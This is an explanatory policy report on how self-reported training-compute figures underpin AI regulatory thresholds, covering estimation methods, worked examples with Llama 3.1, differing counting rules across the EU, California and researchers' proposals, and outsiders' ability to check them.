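# Reliability of self-reported compute and capacity figures in AI thresholds and audits

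## What figures do AI thresholds rest on, and who supplies them?

Governments and AI companies use numerical thresholds to decide which AI models and developers take on extra safety duties. These thresholds are most often based on the amount of computation used to train a model, though some use the size of a computing cluster, a company's revenue or the number of users. In nearly every case, the company that stands to gain or lose from the figure calculates it itself.

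Suppose a developer plans to release a language model in the European Union. Before the main training run, its engineers use the expected number of chips, running time and efficiency to estimate that training will take 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications). *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The engineers' estimate is 9% below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply, and the developer has only the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models of any size.

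In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) told providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A provider whose estimate crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. A provider whose estimate falls short should keep tracking its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. It does not have to report the lower figure, so the Commission has to seek out figures just below the threshold.

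Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under *Article 52*, available on the Commission's site, the Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk when nobody has notified it. However, providers of models under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for the AI Office unless the model counts as one with systemic risk. That usually depends on the same FLOP figure that the documentation would help officials check.

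A model below the compute threshold can still be designated as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because of its capabilities. But the criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces from the Act, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. Developers hold most of that information too.

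### The terms

FLOP measures a total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The two units are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit of the American training thresholds as "floating-point operations per second", although those thresholds are totals.

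Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, usually measured in FLOP. A reference figure is any quantity compared with a threshold, such as a FLOP total, a cluster's capacity, a user count or the budget for a safety test. If the threshold is a share, it also needs a denominator, the total from which the share is calculated. If a company pledges a fifth of its compute to safety research, the amount promised depends heavily on whether it means a fifth of this year's compute or a fifth of what it owned on the day of the pledge.

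A self-reported figure is one that the company subject to the threshold produces and then publishes or files. Self-reporting is the norm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### The thresholds as of December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Illinois came last, and its statute closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table also includes the main threshold based on user numbers, which is in the EU's Digital Services Act. That law covers online platforms and search engines,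 and it can apply to an AI service that works as one of these.

| Instrument | Line | Status | Who works out the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | The provider, which notifies the Commission if it crosses |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed September 2025 | The developer |
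| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines | Signed December 2025 | The developer |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same two lines | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | In force | The platform or search engine, which publishes its own count |
| Company safety frameworks | A multiple of effective compute since the last full assessment: 4× (Anthropic, 2024), 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Voluntary; companies revise them often | The developer |
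| Researchers' proposals for an international agreement | Bans above 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP; some also limit cluster speed | Proposed | Unsettled; the proposals look to outside verification |

Developers have to give regulators very few of these figures. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contact people, but the bill does not require compute figures in that statement or in the transparency report that accompanies a new model. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A company that has concluded it is under 10^26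 operations has no such duty, so the audit cannot catch a mistake in that conclusion. A revenue test, which Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also describes, decides which companies carry the heaviest duties. It at least rests on accounts that companies keep for other purposes.

Two earlier American measures would have brought in compute providers, who know roughly how much computing has taken place, as a second source besides developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports from developers above 10^26 operations and, as Ansari describes, from cloud companies hosting clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. California's SB 1047 would have placed obligations on both developers and compute providers, according to CSIS. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order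 in January 2025.

The company frameworks use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with twice the FLOP it had used at its last assessment, and its framework sets a trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute. If the company estimates that its algorithms have become twice as efficient, the run reaches the trigger. If it estimates a 1.5-fold gain, effective compute has only tripled and the run falls short. The developer supplies both the FLOP count and the adjustment, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

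Proposals for international agreements differ widely in where they set thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight and found numerical thresholds in only four. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the loosest two would ban it above 10^27, a thousand times higher. One would require licensing or monitoring for clusters as small as 16 Nvidia H100 chips, far below any threshold in current law.

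### Why regulators chose compute

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The case for this proxy begins with scaling laws, which describe mathematically how a model's error on its training task falls, quite predictably, as training compute increases. Practical abilities also tend to rise with compute, but less predictably.

Timing is probably the bigger practical advantage. Developers have to budget chips well before training, when there is no model to test. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act cites this "upfront allocation of compute resources" as the reason providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A company can then put security measures in place during training, before there is a finished model to steal.

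Compute can also be checked in principle, because it is a count and leaves traces with other people. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and someone who knows the type of chip and the number of hours can estimate the total operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* contrasts this with capability tests, where two competent evaluators can reach different results on the same model, and a developer who knows a test in advance can train a model to score low on it. GPT-4, which the article places above the EU line, cost "much more" than $100 million according to OpenAI's Sam Altman, so a line at that level also leaves out university groups and most small firms.

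The same article treats a compute threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny. It concedes to critics that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It also concedes that small models trained on biological data may be dangerous far below the general thresholds, which is why the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that neither the AI Act nor the 2023 order, since revoked, imposed any duty based on inference compute, which a model uses to answer its users, although more of it can improve the model's performance.

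Training compute can be checked in principle, but current regimes are not well equipped to check it. Developers have no industry standard for measuring and reporting it. As Ansari points out, a cloud provider's billing records cover only the use of its own services. They also don't cover developers that train in their own data centres.

### Four ways a figure can fail

A reference figure can mislead because it is mismeasured, unclearly defined, out of date or deliberately misstated. It helps to distinguish these causes, since better instruments would correct a measurement error but not a deliberate misstatement.

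Measurement error is the gap between an honest estimate and the true count. The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the result is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For the developer that reported 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP to its own management, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 11.8 × 10^24, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 can meet the accuracy standard even if the true total exceeds the threshold. A single assumption can also determine whether an estimate exceeds a threshold. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model used 200,000 chip-hours of training. Officials assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their theoretical speed and got roughly 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.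 At 40%, the estimate would have been 8.6 × 10^22, below that level.

Accurate counts of a model's training compute can still differ because they use different definitions. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long main stage of training, whereas the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training text with an existing model, the usual count is 8 × 10^24 and the Commission's is 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer had made that text publicly accessible, it could have left the 3 × 10^24 out of the Commission's count.

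A compute figure can be correct when reported and become outdated later. Suppose the developer's figure of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP is exactly correct on the day of release, and the company uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training over the following months. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the total is now 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP and the duties apply. A document that still gives the old figure is now wrong. Thresholds can also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The drafters of the EU's code of practice on safety wrote, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, that they had worked on the assumption of 5 to 15 providers.

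A developer deliberately misstates its compute if it logs 1.2 × 10^25 and reports 9.8 × 10^24, or reports nothing. In the EU, a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Illinois bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute total does not clearly fall into either prohibited category.

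Much of the underreporting that might worry a regulator involves no lying. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute. A developer can report well under the true total by choosing the lowest defensible figure for how heavily its chips were used and the narrowest defensible reading of what counts. An outsider can't distinguish that number from a careful one without seeing the assumptions behind it. The Commission expects providers to document those assumptions, but an official would have to ask to see them.

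## How is the compute used to train a model counted?

Developers estimate training compute either by multiplying the time their chips spent on training by the speed of those chips, or by working out from the model's design how many operations the training required. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines and lets providers use either one or a method of their own.

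Few developers publish enough for an outsider to do both calculations for the same model. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Meta released it in July 2024, but the calculations are still done the same way.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, and H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the operations the chips perform as a share of their theoretical maximum, averaged over the training period. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results.

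On the model card for Llama 3.1, a summary sheet that accompanies the model, Meta puts the training of the 405B version at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the figure already combines N and L. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta's engineers measured their utilisation. At peak speed, the sum is:

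30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That figure is an upper limit, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reports that language-model training usually reaches 20% to 60% of peak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the utilisation the estimator assumes.

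| Assumed utilisation | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Low end of the usual range |
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | A cautious guess |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | The rate that reproduces Meta's published total |
| 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Meta's own measurement on 16,384 chips |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | The rate in the Commission's worked examples |
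| 60% | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | High end of the usual range |

Raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 50% increases the compute estimate by two-thirds. For Llama this has no legal effect in the EU, since the total would fall below 10^25 only if utilisation were under about 9%. Utilisation would have to exceed 91% for the model to cross the American threshold of 10^26. The choice of utilisation matters for models within about a factor of two of a threshold.

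The other inputs can also be wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cluster of about 24,000 chips, but Meta used at most 16,000 of them for pre-training, so taking the cluster's size as N would overstate it by half. The 39.3 million GPU-hours on Meta's model card cover three models, and are 27% more than the 405B model used. Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in an 8-bit format, twice the 16-bit figure. Pairing the 8-bit peak with a utilisation rate measured against the 16-bit one would double the estimate.

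### Counting from the model's design

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a large dense transformer (the standard design for language models, in the version that uses every parameter on every token), the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes during training.

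The 6 is the number of operations needed for each parameter and each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model's error, takes about twice as many. Two operations carry the error signal back through the layer, and another two calculate how much this parameter contributed to the error and add that to a tally for the whole batch of text.

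*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the 405B model's pre-training. So:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure covers pre-training only and matches the total that Meta's engineers published. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that the supervised fine-tuning that followed, in which the model learns from example answers, used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training figure.

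The simple formula omits the compute transformers use to compare each token with others in the same passage, a step known as attention. This compute per token grows with the length of the passage. Llama 3.1 405B trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with some 5% of the training on passages of about 131,000. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues that includes this step gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is about 6% low. Nvidia's benchmarking notes for the same model use 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training passage of 8,192 tokens, where the simple formula gives 1.99 × 10^16. Scaled up to 15.6 trillion tokens, Nvidia's figure implies 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

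A gap of 6% to 9% is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation. It would widen if developers trained mainly on very long passages, and Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula in that case. The Commission's safeguard against this looks weak. A footnote to the annex allows the shortcut when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage, and a model with 405 billion parameters meets that condition at any passage length in use.

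### Why the two estimates differ

Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is about 35% of the 1.1 × 10^26 that the chips could have performed at peak, but Meta's engineers report utilisation of 38% to 43%. If the chips ran at those rates for all 30.84 million chip-hours, they performed 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, 10% to 25% more than the architecture estimate.

Most of the difference probably comes from downtime and attention. The measured rates cover only the time the cluster was training, and training often stopped. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, 419 of them unexpected, mostly from hardware faults, and reports "higher than 90% effective training time" over the run. If the GPU-hours on the model card include the interruptions, average utilisation was roughly 41% × 90%, or 37%, and the hardware estimate becomes 4.05 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues get almost exactly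 the same figure when they include attention. The agreement is partly luck, because "higher than 90%" is imprecise and Meta defines the hours only as the total GPU time needed to train each model, which leaves unclear whether interruptions are included.

The two methods are also less independent than they look. In Nvidia's notes, utilisation is the number of operations the model's design requires for one training step, divided by the product of the step's duration, the number of chips and their peak speed. The numerator is an architecture estimate, so a developer who multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and this kind of utilisation gets that estimate back, including any errors. The hardware method does add independent information in the chip-hours, which come from scheduling systems or cloud bills rather than from the model's design. They set a ceiling on the total, and an implied utilisation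 of 15% or 80% would be a reason to ask questions.

Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that regulators require both and compare the threshold with the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. (The annex to their study says harmonic mean. For two estimates a factor of 1.4 apart, the results differ by little more than 1%.)

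The Commission requires only one estimate. Suppose a developer gets 9.0 × 10^24 from its token count and 1.12 × 10^25 from its chip-hours. The two figures are within 30% of each other, so each could fall inside the margin of error that the Commission accepts. Their geometric mean is just over the 10^25 threshold. Under the current guidelines, the developer can still use the token count, if that is its honest best judgement, and conclude that the presumption of systemic risk does not apply.

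The Commission says it allows a 30% margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example when a provider makes its estimate before training ends. For Llama, a 30% margin around 3.8 × 10^25 would cover hardware estimates that assume utilisation between about 24% and 45%, but not the 50% that the Commission uses in its own examples. Providers are also expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. Erben and colleagues propose that they also record the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, measured utilisation rates, training time and parameter counts. Someone else could use those records to redo the hardware-based estimate, but would also need the number of training tokens to redo the architecture-based one.

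Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if only one is used. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a company's trade secrets than parameter and token counts do. Cloud providers could also confirm some of the inputs. Its main weakness is that a total in chip-hours doesn't show how many operations each technique used, which matters when a law counts only some techniques. Logs for individual chips would also be unwieldy because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so they suggest that regulators accept cluster-wide averages.

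### Designs that need a different sum

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them, so P in the formula should be the number of parameters active for each token. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 9 × 10^25, which is ten times too high and well over the EU threshold. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because companies often announce the total.

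Training that changes only part of a model also needs a smaller multiplier. Meta's engineers kept the language model's parameters fixed while training the component that lets Llama 3 handle images. Each fixed parameter requires four operations per token, because the chip still passes the error signal through it but doesn't compute a correction for it.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating each token takes a forward pass, about two operations per active parameter, and training on that token takes another six. If a developer has the model generate 100 answers to a question and trains on the best 10, the total per active parameter, for each token of answer length, is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 operations. The simple formula, applied to the 10 answers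 used for training, gives 60.

The imbalance was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move took 10^11, so a count of the training alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. By contrast, they estimate that preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in its pre-training.

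For current reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, the share is somewhere in between, and developers mostly don't disclose it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and say they have little insight into how other companies' reasoning training works. The hardware method works better here because the chip-hours cover both generating text and learning. The developer still needs a separate utilisation rate for each phase, since the rate from pre-training may not hold when the model is generating text.

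The formula could also be a poor fit for very low-precision training. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simple additions on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier for such a model might fall from 6 to about 0.16, based on the energy the operations use. But the EU threshold counts operations, and the Commission wants every floating-point operation counted equally whatever its precision, so it is unclear whether an energy saving should lower the total.

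### Which work counts as training

A developer that can count operations reliably must still decide which ones to include in a model's total. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the total covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is therefore that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts.

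Training compute includes any compute that directly updates the parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), even output that is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. When a developer merges several models, or starts a new one from existing weights (the trained values of the parameters), the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

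Several costs need not be counted:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data;
- model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments that improve the model only through what staff learned from them;
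- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations in order to save memory.

The last exclusion affects the hardware method. Chips often repeat work during training because there isn't room to store every intermediate result. A raw count of their operations would include the repeats, so a developer would have to subtract them.

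A single model can also have two correct totals. The provider uses the broad count to decide whether the model has crossed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and this narrower count determines whether the model has crossed the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

California's definition is much shorter. As the California Department of Technology reproduces it, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or teacher models (the stronger models used in distillation). A developer could reasonably argue that generating synthetic text happens before the "original training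 run" and so doesn't count, though a regulator could reasonably respond that the run would have been a different one without that text. The law requires the department, when it recommends changes to the definition, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. A list of inclusions like the Commission's would probably make that easier to verify.

Erben and colleagues propose a different rule from the Commission's. They would count compute that updates the final model's parameters, plus compute that produces training signals specific to that model, such as the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They would leave out reusable synthetic data, mainly because it can easily be used to train other models and generating it doesn't directly update the final model's parameters. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a data set a model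 had written, and that the rules shouldn't treat a developer that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

The gap is wider for models assembled from other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule for combined weights would give 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

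They would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking as long as these together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about a particular one. The 20% is based on the typical error in compute estimates. Near a threshold, however, this allowance could matter a good deal. If the untracked work were left out of the total, a developer that tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used more than 1.1 × 10^25.

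### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often take a model that another company has released and train it further. The Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

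A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that wants to know whether it has crossed that threshold has to rely on Meta's figure, so an error by Meta carries over to the company's legal status. If Meta had estimated its total from chip-hours at 50% utilisation, the threshold would have been 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

When the modifying company can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this fallback is just over a quarter of the threshold under the normal rule. A large developer that withholds its training figure therefore makes it harder for companies that build on its model to stay outside the rules,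 and one that overstates the figure makes it easier.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold instead. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, however large the original was. The modifying company would still have needed to know whether the original was covered, but not how far it exceeded the threshold. The law that California did pass defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. A company that uses a small fraction of that to fine-tune another firm's frontier model doesn't seem to qualify.

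### Seven principles for compute accounting

Developers can understate a model's development cost or compute by choosing what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles, covering both cost and compute, that are meant to limit this.

1. Count everything that the developer spends on the project upstream of the final system. This includes creating data, training teacher models and runs that the developer later discarded.
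2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed and that the developer obtained for free. Regulators may want an exception for anything that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude it from the count.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material from the training data. The developer should have to justify each exclusion in a form that auditors can check.
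4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. A developer that buys text from another company's model can't see the hardware behind it, but can estimate the compute from the price.
5. Require an itemised report that lists each activity, the calculation behind its total, and the reasons for any estimate or exclusion.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that crossing either one is enough. Machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and uses none, so a developer facing a single threshold could switch from one to the other.
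7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

The first principle, which is the most demanding, targets what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole. A developer can train a powerful teacher model, use its output to train a second model with much less compute, and report only the compute for the second. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the compute for training DeepSeek-R1, although by their account V3 learned partly from R1's output. They were responding to a draft of the Commission's guidelines, which they describe as counting teacher models. The final guidelines leave out the training of teacher models, so the loophole is open in the EU. The compute used to run the teacher still counts if the teacher's output stays private, but it is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

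However, Erben and colleagues point out that one teacher may help train many models, and that nobody knows how to work out how much of its training compute passed into each. Counting all of it for each model would put quite modest models over the threshold, while dividing it up would need a formula that does not exist yet. This seems a good reason to list the teacher's compute separately from the model's own total, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the records. The itemised report in the fifth principle would allow a separate listing.

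The third principle has a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues want to avoid a rule that discourages safety work by counting the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues warn against excluding safety techniques, because they are often hard to separate from techniques that make a model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions carefully could be either. Casper and colleagues accept that there is no clean division, and rely on auditable justifications to limit abuse. The Commission avoided most of the argument by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, which don't change the model's parameters, and counting any training that does.

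SB 1047's main test would have applied only to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so a developer could have avoided it by staying under either figure. Under their sixth principle, Casper and colleagues would cover a developer that exceeded either one. They concede that detailed accounting adds to companies' workload and that sending sensitive information to regulators creates security risks.

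### One model under four definitions

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. By the simple formula, the main run takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 2 trillion tokens and is trained on all of them. At eight operations per parameter per token, this adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of the pre-training text came from a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters. It generated 800 billion tokens at two operations per parameter per token, which took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer had earlier used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train that teacher and another 1.5 × 10^24 on an abandoned first attempt at the new model.

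| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | California Department of Technology (state definition) | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.8 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic text | 0.8 × 10^24 | Counted | Not mentioned | Left out | Counted |
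| Abandoned first attempt | 1.5 × 10^24 | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 20 × 10^24 | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out | Counted |
| **Total** | | **1.02 × 10^25** | **At least 9.4 × 10^24** | **9.4 × 10^24** | **3.2 × 10^25** |

The same project comes out below 10^25 on two of these counts and above it on the other two, with no disagreement about how many operations the chips performed. (California's own threshold is ten times higher, so the model would escape it on any of them.)

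Under the Commission's rules, which govern the 10^25 threshold, the result depends on a few details that only the developer knows. Suppose the developer trained on only 200 billion of the 800 billion tokens the teacher generated. An engineer who counted only those 200 billion would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^23 and report a total of 9.6 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The guidelines require counting all 800 billion, which puts the model over it.

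The developer could then publish the synthetic text, which would remove its 8 × 10^23 FLOP from the count and return the total to 9.4 × 10^24. But if the engineers had started the main run from the weights of the abandoned attempt instead of from scratch, the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used in that attempt would also count, and the total would be 1.09 × 10^25 even with the text published. To check this, an auditor would need the record of which saved weights the main run started from.

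## Can outsiders tell whether a reported training figure is right?

Outsiders can often check whether a developer's published training figures are consistent with each other, but they can rarely tell whether the developer left something out. Most leading companies now publish so little that outsiders have to estimate total training compute themselves, and these estimates are often too imprecise to show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

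### Estimating a figure that nobody has published

Many of the estimates in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database covers more than 3,700 models. According to *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, staff use the developer's reported figure if there is one. Otherwise, they use the architecture method or the hardware method, if they have the inputs. They prefer the architecture method because the hardware method usually requires an outsider to assume a utilisation rate, typically 30% to 50% for a large run.

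The hardware method can work with very little information. For ImageGPT, an image model, the developer reported in a blog post that the large version took roughly 2,500 days of computing on Nvidia's V100 chip. Epoch's staff assumed 30% utilisation, and they assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a major company trained the model in 2020. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Outsiders can also estimate chip-hours from a remark about cost. Dividing the cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the chip-hours, which can then be used in the hardware formula. Willison (2025) reports in a blog post that Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. From comments like this, Epoch estimated the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

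That range is wide because outsiders know neither the price Anthropic paid nor its utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the reverse conversion, from FLOP to dollars, for two Chinese companies. It uses prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With those ranges, a $30 million run could have used between 5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cost alone would not show whether the model had crossed the EU threshold.

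When Epoch has neither hardware details nor a cost, it estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, staff use models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute. They then read off how much compute would produce the unknown model's score, and take the median across benchmarks. To test the method, they hid the known figures and estimated them from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it over the EU threshold.

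The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because it relies on a curve fitted to older models and developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute. For this reason, Epoch gave no benchmark-based figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, since these models use extra compute when they answer, which may change how their scores relate to training compute.

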